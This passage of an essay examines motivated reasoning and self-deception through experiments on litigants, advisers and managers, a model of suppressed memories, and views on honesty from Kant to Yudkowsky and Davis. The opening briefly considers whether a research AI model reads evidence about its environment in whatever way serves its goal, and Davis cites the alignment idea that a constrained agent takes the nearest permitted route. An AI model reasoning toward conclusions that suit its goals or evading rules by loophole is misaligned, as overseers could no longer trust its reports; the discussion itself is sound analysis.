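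This is weak evidence that models have no motives, because a model has no party loyalty for such instructions to strengthen. Pate and colleagues cite other studies in which models showed human-like bias after researchers assigned them a persona. But a model playing a partisan may only be imitating how partisans write.

A better test would keep the evidence the same and change which conclusion helps the model finish its task. Suppose the research model could complete its exercise only on the real internet. If it then read the same mixed evidence as showing that the internet was real, its reasoning would be motivated by its goal. If it still concluded that it was in a replica, a learned expectation would be the better explanation. Anthropic came close to this test by letting the model give up, but measured whether the model stopped, not how it read the evidence.

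## Checks that work without noticing the bias

People who can't detect a bias in their own reasoning can still change the conditions they reason under. For example, they can judge the evidence before finding out which conclusion would suit them, or compare their past predictions with what happened.

### The motorcycle case

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied such checks with a mock lawsuit. A motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two students, one playing each party, read the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas case and have 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes of delay costs each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they don't agree in time, the driver pays $30,560, the amount a real judge awarded after reading the same file. Before negotiating, each student predicts the judge's award and earns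 a small bonus for coming close.

In the first experiment in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018), with 160 students, plaintiffs predicted $38,953 on average, about $8,400 too high, and defendants predicted $24,426, about $6,100 too low. When estimating what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement, plaintiffs averaged $37,028 and defendants $19,318.

These mistakes need not have prevented a settlement. Suppose a plaintiff expects the judge to award P, a defendant expects D, and holding out to the end would cost each of them F in further fees. The plaintiff should accept any offer above P − F, and the defendant should pay anything up to D + F, so they have room to settle if

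P − D < 2F

According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), holding out from the beginning cost each student $25,000 in fees. The average plaintiff should therefore have accepted anything above about $14,000, and the average defendant should have been willing to pay up to about $49,000. But the range of settlements both sides should accept shrinks as the students use up their time, because they can't save fees they have already paid. In a later experiment, the predictions of pairs who failed to settle were $41,800 apart on average. For a pair that far apart, there are settlements both should accept at the start, but none after the first five minutes.

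In another version, some students read the file and made their predictions before learning which side they were on. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that these students showed no self-serving bias, as expected, since they did not yet have a side to favour. They also settled more easily, even after learning their side. Autor suggests that it is easier to interpret information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made.

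The effect may be small, however. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on computers. Students who knew their role from the start again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis that there was no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful, which seems too favourable given these results.

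If people learn their role only after reading the file, it can't affect how they read it. But as Babcock and colleagues point out, people in a real collision know from the start whether they were riding the motorcycle. A law firm could get some of the benefit by having a colleague assess the file without knowing who the client is. This would take up the colleague's time, and a lawyer who wanted a favourable answer could still leave awkward documents out of the file.

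### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues also tested a check for people who already know their side. They had 98 business students negotiate the motorcycle case in pairs. In about half the pairs, both students first listed the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
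| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

These effects are large but come from only 49 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the prediction gap runs from about $3,000 to $31,000.

The students who made lists had also read that disputants often overlook their own weaknesses, and that judges tend to award less than plaintiffs expect and more than defendants expect, so they knew which way to adjust their predictions. But in an earlier experiment, Babcock and Loewenstein had found that telling people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves, which is consistent with the bias blind spot. The list therefore probably made most of the difference, though knowing which way to adjust may have helped.

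When Don suspected his own reasoning and tried to correct it, he had to estimate how likely he was to be biased and by how much. Someone who lists the weaknesses of their case needs neither estimate, because writing the list makes them consider evidence they had neglected. It takes a few minutes, and nobody else has to see it. But Don could easily evade the exercise by listing only a trivial weakness, such as a slightly long introduction, or by listing a serious objection and immediately explaining it away.

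### Considering the opposite

Making such a list is one way of "considering the opposite". Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In one experiment, people read studies for and against the view that capital punishment deters murder. The researchers told some of them to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. According to Babcock and colleagues, considering the opposite eliminated the bias, but instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not.

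Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, also found that simply asking people to be neutral had no detectable effect. In his classes, 391 law students took random roles in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading and then predicted how the real court would rule. More than 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued against it. In most classes, the students had learned their roles no more than about 40 minutes earlier. In the last two semesters, half the students read a reminder before predicting that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. Because the reminder was tested in only those two semesters, the study could have missed a small effect.

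Helping people to tolerate unpleasant feelings, as in the 2026 report on Danish voters, does not seem to work either.

An instruction to be fair probably fails because most people think they are being fair already. Imagining the opposite result gives them a second judgment to compare with the first. Don, for example, could imagine that the same referees had praised his article in equally specific terms, and ask whether he would then have decided that they had misunderstood it. (Researchers can run this kind of comparison on a language model instead of imagining it, as Zhou and colleagues did.)

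But treating opposite results alike can be a mistake. Anna, who was 90% confident of a claim, was right to trust an unknown source more if it affirmed the claim than if it denied it. If she trusted it equally in both cases, she would be ignoring what she already knew. She would do better to estimate the report's likelihood ratio and update on it once.

Considering the opposite also does not correct for missing evidence. Betty could judge all the evidence she found about her candidate fairly and still be far too confident. She would have to look where unfavourable evidence was likely to be, for example by asking the rival campaign.

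Listing counterarguments can help even when no motive is involved. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts relied less on a number someone had suggested to them if they listed arguments against it. This is useful because it is often unclear whether a bias is motivated. Spamann points out that people remain biased towards their assigned side even after they have given up the role and no longer have a reason to favour it. Their predictions are wrong in the same way whatever the cause, so they can use the same check.

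### Choosing what to find out first

People can also choose to judge the evidence before learning what they stand to gain. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) tested whether they would, in experiments with more than 9,000 participants. An adviser recommends one of two products to a client. Product A has a 60% chance of paying the client $2. A coin toss has determined whether product B is high quality, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or low quality, with a 40% chance. The adviser sees one random draw from product B and learns which product will earn them a 15-cent commission.

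If the draw pays nothing, product B is three times as likely to be low quality as high quality. Its chance of paying the client is 50%, so an honest adviser recommends A. If the draw pays $2, B's chance of paying the client is 67%, so an honest adviser recommends B.

In the first experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia randomized whether advisers saw the commission or the draw first. When the commission was for the worse product, 79% of advisers who saw the commission first recommended that product, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. Both groups knew the commission before they gave their advice. Many of the 62% presumably knew their advice was bad, and changing the order can't prevent deliberate dishonesty.

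Other advisers could choose whether to see the draw or the commission first. When the choice was free, 45% of ordinary online participants and 55% of people who said they worked in finance or law chose to see the draw first. In one group, 30% paid 5 cents, a third of the commission, to see the draw first. In another, 41% paid 5 cents to see the commission first.

At least some of the people who chose to see the draw first seem to have foreseen their own bias and wanted to avoid it. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked for reasons, 41% of the online participants who chose the draw first, and 53% of the professionals who did, said they wanted to limit bias. Only 5% and 7% of those who chose to see the commission first gave that reason. In a later task, about 55% of those who had preferred to see the draw first chose not to learn their commission until they had given their advice, compared with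 about 31% of the others.

The reason 41% paid to see the commission first is less clear. An adviser who only wanted the money could have waited and recommended the paid product anyway. These advisers may have wanted to feel better about recommending it, to satisfy their curiosity, or to avoid thinking about the draw. When the commission was 1 cent, just 13% paid 5 cents to see it first. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia interpret this as evidence that people foresee how the order will affect them, but few people would pay 5 cents to learn about a 1-cent commission for any reason.

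Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also asked 498 outsiders to choose the order for an adviser. This test is more informative because the outsiders had no curiosity of their own to satisfy. Among those who would earn money if the adviser recommended the product with the commission, 58% chose to show the commission first, compared with 44% of those who would earn money if the adviser gave good advice. Some people therefore foresee the effect, but if everyone had foreseen it and cared only about the money, the figures would have been 100% and 0%.

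The computer sometimes gave advisers the order they had not chosen. Those who had wanted to see the commission first recommended the paid product about 10 percentage points less often if they saw the draw first, so the check works even on people who would rather avoid it. Those who had wanted to see the draw first recommended the paid product about 9 points more often if they saw the commission first, so their good intentions did not fully protect them.

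These results also bear on the dynamic puzzle. Seeing the commission first made advisers more likely to give self-serving advice even when they had deliberately chosen that order, so perhaps people can plan to bias themselves and succeed. But the evidence that these advisers deceived themselves is weak. Those who chose and got this order reacted less to the draw even when it favoured the product that paid them, so they may simply have given it less attention.

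Outside an experiment, somebody else usually has to withhold the commission from the adviser, who may guess it or look it up. An adviser can also judge the product honestly and then revise that judgment after learning the commission. Writing down the first judgment would at least make the change visible. Organisations have a reason to require the check, because the advisers who chose to see the draw first were also less selfish in a separate task, so they probably needed it least.

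### Blind analysis in physics

Scientists who know what answer to expect can also be biased in how they look for mistakes. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the example of Robert Millikan, whose measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low. According to Feynman, later measurements rose only gradually to the right value, because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their number was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

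Blind analysis is designed to prevent bias from affecting a result. In one form, a computer or an outsider adds a secret number to the result. The researchers correct errors and settle on their methods while they can see only the altered result, then remove the secret number and publish the true result, whatever it is. In the muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a particle called the muon, two people outside the research team set a clock to a secret frequency, so the team could not calculate the true result until they learned that frequency.

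The man who rechecked his calculation of whether he could afford a house only if the answer was no could do something similar. A friend could set up his spreadsheet to show "A" or "B" without telling him which meant yes. He would check the formulas until he decided he was finished, and only then ask what the letter meant, so a yes would get the same checks as a no.

Blind analysis stops people from adjusting their methods, or deciding when to stop checking, according to whether they like the answer. But it also hides absurd answers, which are often the first sign of a mistake. And it works only when the answer can be hidden while people examine the evidence, so it wouldn't help Don, who can't read the referees' comments without seeing what they thought of his article. A determined physicist could evade the check by working out the secret number, or by finding a reason to redo the analysis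 after learning the result. Physicists can make the second tactic harder by agreeing beforehand to publish the original analysis alongside any later one.

### Scored forecasts

People can also write down how likely they think various outcomes are and score the forecasts later. A common method, the Brier score, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true chance of c and someone forecasts r, the expected penalty is

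c × (1 − c) + (r − c)²

The forecast does not affect the first part, and the second is zero only if r equals c, so people do best by reporting the chance accurately.

Chao and colleagues describe a study that asked 481 American litigators how likely they were to achieve their minimum goal in a case they expected to go to trial. The median answer was 70%, but only 56% achieved their goal. If all of them had forecast 70%, their average squared error would have been 0.266, compared with 0.246 if they had all forecast 56%.

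Such a small penalty is unlikely to make anyone more honest with themselves. Even much larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking in most of the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues. Scoring is more useful for the record it produces. A lawyer who discovers that her 70% forecasts come true 56% of the time has an outside figure, which Don lacked, and can start saying 56% without ever finding out which evidence she misread.

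Experience alone does not seem to have this effect. In research described by Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025), lawyers' forecasts were overconfident, and years of practice made no measurable difference. Babcock and colleagues suggest this is because lawyers who do worse than expected can blame unfair judges. A long written record makes this excuse less plausible, because unfair judges should help a lawyer about as often as they hurt her.

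The lawyer would need more than 40 finished cases to clearly distinguish a gap of 14 percentage points from luck, which could take years. Scoring also works only for questions that eventually get a clear answer. She could evade scoring by forecasting only easy cases, setting goals so vague that she can claim to have met them, or dismissing her worst misses as exceptions. To prevent this, someone else should choose the cases and write down in advance what will count as success.

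For a single case, Chao and colleagues propose showing several hundred online mock jurors short versions of both sides' arguments. In their example, 324 of 800 jurors find the defendant liable and award an average of $1.42 million, so the claim is worth about 0.405 × $1.42 million, or $575,100. The jurors have no stake, and each side presents its own arguments, so neither can weaken the other's. But Chao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well such jurors predict real verdicts. They also have a financial motive, since all three are principals of a company that sells case evaluations.

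## Honesty rules for an agent that models itself

A lawyer who scores her forecasts can look up how often she was wrong. Most people have to rely on memory, and they may remember their successes better than their failures. Someone who knows this about herself has to decide how far to trust her memory and what she can honestly tell others based on it.

### Remembering no bad news

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) models a person who receives news about her prospects and can change how likely she is to remember it. She might dwell on praise, avoid reminders of a failure or, like Don, look for reasons to dismiss a critical referee. She can lose memories but not invent them, so if she remembers no bad news, either there was none or she has suppressed it.

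Suppose the news is good with probability q, and she suppresses bad news with probability s. If she knows this and recalls no bad news, her credence that the news was good should be

q / (q + (1 − q) × s)

Suppose a founder tried out her product on some customers last year and remembers no serious complaints. If q and s are both 0.5, she should be 67% confident that the feedback was good. If she naively took her memory at face value, she would be certain. If she always suppresses bad news, so that s is 1, she should be 50% confident, the same as before she asked any customers.

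A person who knows that she suppresses bad news loses trust in good news that she really did receive. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a ruler whose courtiers dare not report bad news, and who therefore can't be sure of their good reports either. A fully aware person in the self-signalling model discounts her own flattering statements for a similar reason.

People who make this correction can't be overconfident on average. If q and s are both 0.5, a quarter of founders have lost bad news and are too hopeful by 0.67, while half had good news and are too doubtful by 0.33. These errors cancel out. But most of them can still be overconfident. If q is 0.2 and s is 0.9, 72% of founders are too hopeful by 0.22, and 20% are too doubtful by 0.78.

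Real people are probably somewhere between naive and fully aware. Bénabou and Tirole allow for this by multiplying s in the formula by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how aware the person is. A half-aware founder would be 80% confident that her feedback was good.

### Why the habit persists

Suppressing bad news may help an agent even if she will later allow for having done so. Good's theorem, which would imply that losing free information can't help her, doesn't apply here because she will give too little weight to the future when the time comes to act, like the drinker who could not rely on himself to abstain.

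Suppose her company will fail unless she puts in another month of hard work. If she does, it has a 60% chance of surviving if the feedback was good and a 20% chance if it was bad. Survival is worth 100 to her. She doesn't yet know how unpleasant the work will be: there is a 60% chance that it will cost her 15 and a 40% chance that it will cost her 25. When the month arrives, she will give survival only half its weight. (These numbers are invented, but the structure is Bénabou and Tirole's.)

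After bad feedback, survival is worth 20 to her in expectation, so she wants to do the work if it takes 15 in effort but not if it takes 25. If she remembers the feedback, she will count that 20 as 10 and do nothing. If she suppresses it and then trusts her memory completely, she will think she has a 60% chance, count survival as 30, and do the work in either case. She gains 5 if the work takes 15 and loses 5 if it takes 25, for an average gain of 1, so she suppresses the feedback.

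If she always does this and knows it, she will put her chance of success at 40% whatever the feedback was, and work only if the cost is 15. After bad feedback this is even better, with an average gain of 3. But after good feedback she should work at either cost, and now she gives up if the cost is 25. That loses her 35 two times in five, or 14 on average. Since good and bad feedback are equally likely, the habit leaves her 5.5 worse off on average.

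The agent keeps suppressing bad news because she decides whether to suppress it only when the news is bad, and at that point suppressing it always looks worthwhile. The habit hurts her when the news is good, and by then she can't make her memory any more credible.

Two people with the same abilities and willpower can also end up with different habits. Suppose the chances of the two costs were reversed, so that the work was more likely to cost 25. A founder who trusted her memory would lose 1 on average by suppressing bad feedback, so she would not suppress it and could go on trusting her memory. A founder who already distrusted her memory would gain 2 on average, so she would suppress the feedback and have good reason to go on distrusting her memory. Bénabou and Tirole call such patterns "self-traps".

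Suppression can help. If there were only a 10% chance that the work would cost 25, the founder would gain 4.5 on average after bad news and lose 3.5 after good news. In general, the habit is more likely to help people with weak willpower who would rarely skip something worthwhile out of self-doubt.

Someone harmed by the habit would do better to commit herself before the news arrives. Charles Darwin, whom Bénabou and Tirole quote, made it a rule to write down at once any fact or thought that went against his results, because he had found he forgot those more easily than favourable ones. The founder could have customers also send their comments to her business partner.

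But she also has to keep her rule. *Willpower and personal rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) argues that people keep such rules partly to protect their opinion of their own willpower, since a lapse would be evidence that they will lapse again. But a person who can forget complaints may also forget failing to write one down, so it is safer for her rule to depend on her business partner than on her self-respect.

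### Flattering memories in the laboratory and at work

The model depends on people forgetting bad news more readily than good news, and experiments support this. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, found that positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback faded. People accurately remembered feedback about a test of cognitive ability right after receiving it, but a month later their memories were biased. This could help explain why experiments on good and bad news conflict, since those that measure beliefs immediately may miss the bias.

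Zimmermann also found that paying people for accuracy reduced the bias, but in experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, bigger bonuses mostly failed to reduce wishful thinking. Perhaps people can search their memories harder when they are paid to, but can't look again at a pattern they saw for a fraction of a second.

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied 239 managers at a chain of food and drink shops. Every quarter the company ranked its managers, paid them bonuses based on rank, sent each of them the complete ranking and discussed it with them. The researchers offered managers about $22 for correctly predicting which fifth of the next ranking they would be in, and $1.50 for recalling, to within ten places, a rank they had received about two months earlier.

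Compared with a statistical forecast from their past results, 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% were underconfident. Experienced managers were about as overconfident as the rest, so years of feedback had not corrected them. Managers who had ranked near the top remembered their rank quite accurately, but the others made large errors, mostly in their own favour. Managers with flattering memories were especially likely to make overconfident predictions.

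Ordinary forgetting would not produce this pattern. It should have made the top managers remember their ranks as too low by about as much as the bottom managers remembered theirs as too high, and managers in the middle should have erred in both directions. But a manager who had forgotten the number might have guessed it from a high opinion of their own ability. The opinion would then have caused the false memory rather than resulted from it, but that would not explain why the manager kept that opinion after so many rankings.

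The managers don't seem to have fully corrected for their own forgetting either. If they had, their errors should have roughly cancelled out, but their predictions were on average about half a quintile too high. This is only a rough test, because they named the quintile they thought most likely and did not give probabilities for all five.

Investors show similar biases. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?* describes three studies of about 900 investors, who remembered their past investments as better than they had been and were overconfident about future ones. Conlon, an economist who works on memory and belief, notes that biased memories and biased expectations also appear together in research on self-control.

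### What people should punish

Suppose an investor asks the founder whether her company will survive. If the feedback was bad, she could lie, admit that the company will probably fail, or persuade herself that it will survive and say so sincerely. What investors punish partly determines how tempting each option is.

The following table is only an illustration. The founder gains 6 if she convinces the investor that the company will survive, 1 in goodwill if she admits that it will probably fail, and 0 if she says nothing. She loses 2 through worse decisions if she persuades herself that it will survive, and 20 if she is punished. The company's chances are the same as before, and investors always detect whatever they have decided to punish.

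| Feedback and what the founder does | Investors punish conscious lies | Investors punish predictions that turn out wrong | Investors punish lies and mishandled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad; predicts failure | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Bad; lies | −14 | −10 | −14 |
| Bad; persuades herself, then predicts survival | 4 | −12 | −16 |
| Good; predicts survival | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| Either; says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

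If investors punish only conscious lies, a founder with bad feedback does best by deceiving herself. Trivers thought this was one of the advantages self-deception gives a deceiver. If investors punish every prediction that turns out wrong, self-deception no longer helps, but even a careful founder with good feedback does better to say nothing, because she will be wrong 40% of the time.

The third rule works best in the table because it assumes that investors can tell how a founder handled her evidence. In practice, they would sometimes be wrong. With these payoffs, they would have to catch more than 15% of self-deceivers to make admitting the truth more attractive than self-deception, and wrongly punish fewer than 30% of careful founders to keep them talking. Investors could also ask a founder how likely she thinks success is, as a percentage, and score her answer against the outcome. This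 would not punish her for honest uncertainty, but they would need many forecasts to judge her, and she may have only one company.

Founders also don't use such a table to decide whether to deceive themselves. The persuasion experiments suggest that people become more confident when confidence benefits them, so rewarding sincere falsehoods probably encourages them. It is less clear that punishment would discourage them, because founders may not notice that they are deceiving themselves. Punishing a founder for keeping no record of complaints seems more promising, since she knows whether she keeps one.

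### Kant and Clifford

Immanuel Kant thought lying was wrong even when it harmed nobody. An essay in VQR, an American literary magazine, quotes his claim that a liar "throws away and…annihilates his dignity as a human being". In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant treats truthfulness as a duty people owe to themselves and condemns "inner lies" as well as spoken ones. He thought dishonesty towards oneself spreads into dealings with other people.

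On this view, the founder should not talk herself into believing in her company even if no investor ever asks about it. The view's strength is that it removes the reward for self-deception, because believing a false claim doesn't excuse her for making it if she was dishonest with herself in coming to believe it. But it gives her little help in telling whether she was dishonest with herself. Kant noticed that deceiving oneself on purpose seems contradictory, which is the dynamic puzzle. If Mele is right, she could have deceived herself without meaning to, so she could look for an inner lie and find none. Kant also thought people have a duty to examine their own hearts, but research on the introspection illusion suggests that this often fails.

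The mathematician W. K. Clifford placed the duty in how a person forms a belief. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), he imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts that she is seaworthy, but he stifles his doubts by reminding himself how many voyages she has survived. He sincerely believes that she is safe, and she sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to believe this on the evidence he had. In Clifford's view, he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he would have formed the belief in the same way.

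The founder's case is much the same, except that the investor could lose his money rather than his life. Clifford would judge her by whether she asked the customers, read what they wrote and gave it proper weight, regardless of whether she was lying or whether the company survives. She can do these things without being able to see her own motives, so Clifford's duty is easier to follow than Kant's.

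If she has the customers' comments, she should reread them before she answers, and say 60% or 20% depending on what she finds. If she has only her memory, she should allow for what she may have forgotten. With q and s at 0.5, her answer should be 0.67 × 60% + 0.33 × 20%, or about 47%. She should also tell the investor how she reached this figure. Otherwise, an investor who assumes all founders exaggerate might discount it a second time.

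She needs a good estimate of s to do this, and she will probably want s to be low. If she put it at 0.1, her answer would be 56%. She could get a better estimate by writing down complaints about her products for a year, then listing all she can remember before looking at the record. If she remembers half of them, 0.5 is a reasonable figure. It won't be exact, because writing a complaint down may make it easier to remember.

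A common objection to Clifford is that people often have to act before they have enough evidence. He accepted that they may have to act on probabilities. So the founder may work for a month on a company that will probably fail, as long as she doesn't tell herself or the investor that it will probably succeed.

### Permissive views

The psychologist and philosopher William James thought this kind of caution could be self-defeating. In a passage that Bénabou and Tirole quote, he says that someone who has faith that they can make it will find their feet "nerved to its accomplishment". If the founder's confidence gets her through the month, the company at least has a chance.

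But if confidence improves her chances, it justifies believing only in the improved chances. If believing in the company would raise its chance of survival from 20% to 30%, she can believe in a 30% chance without deceiving herself. The argument for self-deception applies only when nothing short of an exaggerated belief would get her to act, as in the example where she had to forget the bad feedback to do the work.

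Even then, she may have a more honest way to motivate herself. In that example, she could agree to pay her business partner 6 if she skipped the month's work. After bad feedback, she would then do the work if it cost her 15, as she had wanted to, but pay the fine if it cost her 25. Counting the fines, she would be 0.3 better off on average than with an honest memory alone, while suppressing the feedback would leave her 5.5 worse off.

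A flattering belief is easier to excuse when nobody relies on it. Huffman and colleagues found that overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, although they hired fewer assistant managers and gave employees less discretion in an experiment. This is a reason not to treat every flattering belief as a serious fault, though the managers might have done better with accurate beliefs.

The investor relies on what the founder says. Suppose he can invest 10 and get back 30 if the company survives. If its chance of survival is 60%, he expects to get back 18, but at 20% he expects only 6. A belief that helps her work can therefore lose him money. Under a permissive view, she might be allowed to keep her optimism while she works, but she should then base her answer to the investor on the customers' comments or ask her partner to answer.

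### Yudkowsky on honesty about lying

Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Yudkowsky, in *Meta-Honesty*, wants a rule that people could keep without pretending they would tell the truth in such cases. He would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in his attic. He also thinks that refusing to answer often doesn't work, because a refusal is suspicious unless the person also refuses whenever they have nothing to hide.

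Yudkowsky's rule is that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and that when someone sincerely asks in what circumstances they would lie, they should give an accurate picture and never lie. They may decline to answer a question designed to find out what they are hiding now. Yudkowsky stresses that being willing in principle to admit to a lie does not make it permissible. Before saying something false, a person should ask whether they could publicly defend lying in that situation. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, gives the example of someone who says they might lie to help a friend unjustly imprisoned by a corrupt government.

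Raising money is not such an emergency, so the founder may not knowingly exaggerate her company's chances. The investor could also ask whether she would ever lie to an investor to save the company, and she would have to answer truthfully. Her answer would help him judge how far to trust her.

Yudkowsky's rule would not protect him if the founder had deceived herself. She could truthfully say that she would never lie to him, and then sincerely give him a figure three times too high. One could extend the rule to cover this by asking people to be equally frank about when they are likely to be wrong in their own favour. She might then tell him that she tends to forget complaints and that he should ask her partner.

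Yudkowsky had hoped that a stricter rule would help with self-deception. He thinks people who ask of everything they say, "Is this statement actually and literally true?", learn to find their way out of the distortions in their own thinking. He worries that meta-honesty may not train this habit. But he doesn't recommend the stricter rule to everyone, because getting through ordinary conversations without any polite falsehoods takes unusual verbal quickness.

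### Davis on judging a falsehood by its function

In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), Zack Davis doubts that the stricter rule would have this effect. He points out that a sentence can be true on one reading and still mislead anyone who takes it in the obvious way. He borrows the idea from AI alignment research that a capable agent forbidden one way of getting what it wants will tend to use the nearest way still allowed. People who want to mislead but refuse to lie may therefore just get better at misleading with true sentences.

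Davis takes his example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government institute wants to discredit an excellent new metal. He imagines the scientist who has to write the report asking, after each sentence, whether it is literally true. The metal may indeed crack after long use, and nobody can entirely rule out an unknown reaction. The finished report contains no lies but misleads the public. The founder could do the same by telling the investor that several customers love her product, without mentioning the forty who stopped using it.

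Davis thinks motivated falsehoods should also count as deception if they work like deception, whether or not the speaker is conscious of any intent. An arithmetic slip is as likely to hurt the person who makes it as to help them, and they will correct it when someone points it out. A motivated mistake tends to favour the person who makes it, and they tend to resist correcting it. Such mistakes also respond to incentives, including blame, so a rule that excuses every unconscious falsehood gives people a reason to stay unconscious of what they are doing.

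The law already works partly this way. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent*, an article on legal responsibility for what AI systems do, that legal intent has never been simply a report on a person's inner state. Courts routinely infer or impute it because they use it to assign blame and manage risk.

The blogger Scott Alexander objects to widening the word "lie" to cover motivated reasoning. He thinks people would use the wider definition against their opponents while excusing the same failings in their friends, and that people called liars are less likely to listen than people called biased. Davis replies that these consequences don't affect whether someone's behaviour is deceptive. He seems right about how to describe the founder, but the consequences matter when deciding what to punish, as the table illustrated. People can also call her answer misleading without calling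 her a liar, and Davis tends to prefer such words when intent is hard to establish.

It is less clear how to apply his test when listeners expect deception. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, also by Davis, considers a predator that lures its prey by imitating their mating signal. If mates and predators send the signal equally often and the prey allow for this, the signal no longer misleads them, so one could argue that it is no longer deceptive. Similarly, if every founder told investors that her company would survive, investors would learn to ignore the claim. This would hurt founders with good feedback, who would not be believed, just as a founder who always suppresses bad news can't believe her own good news.

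To apply Davis's test to the founder, the investor needs more than one of her answers. Suppose she tells him the company has a 60% chance of succeeding, but thinks of several reasons it might fail when her landlord asks her to guarantee the rent personally. She had the same evidence both times, and each conclusion suited her. He then has good reason to discount her next figure, whether or not she noticed what she was doing. If he also wants to know how much to blame her, he could show her the customers' complaints and see whether she changes her answer.
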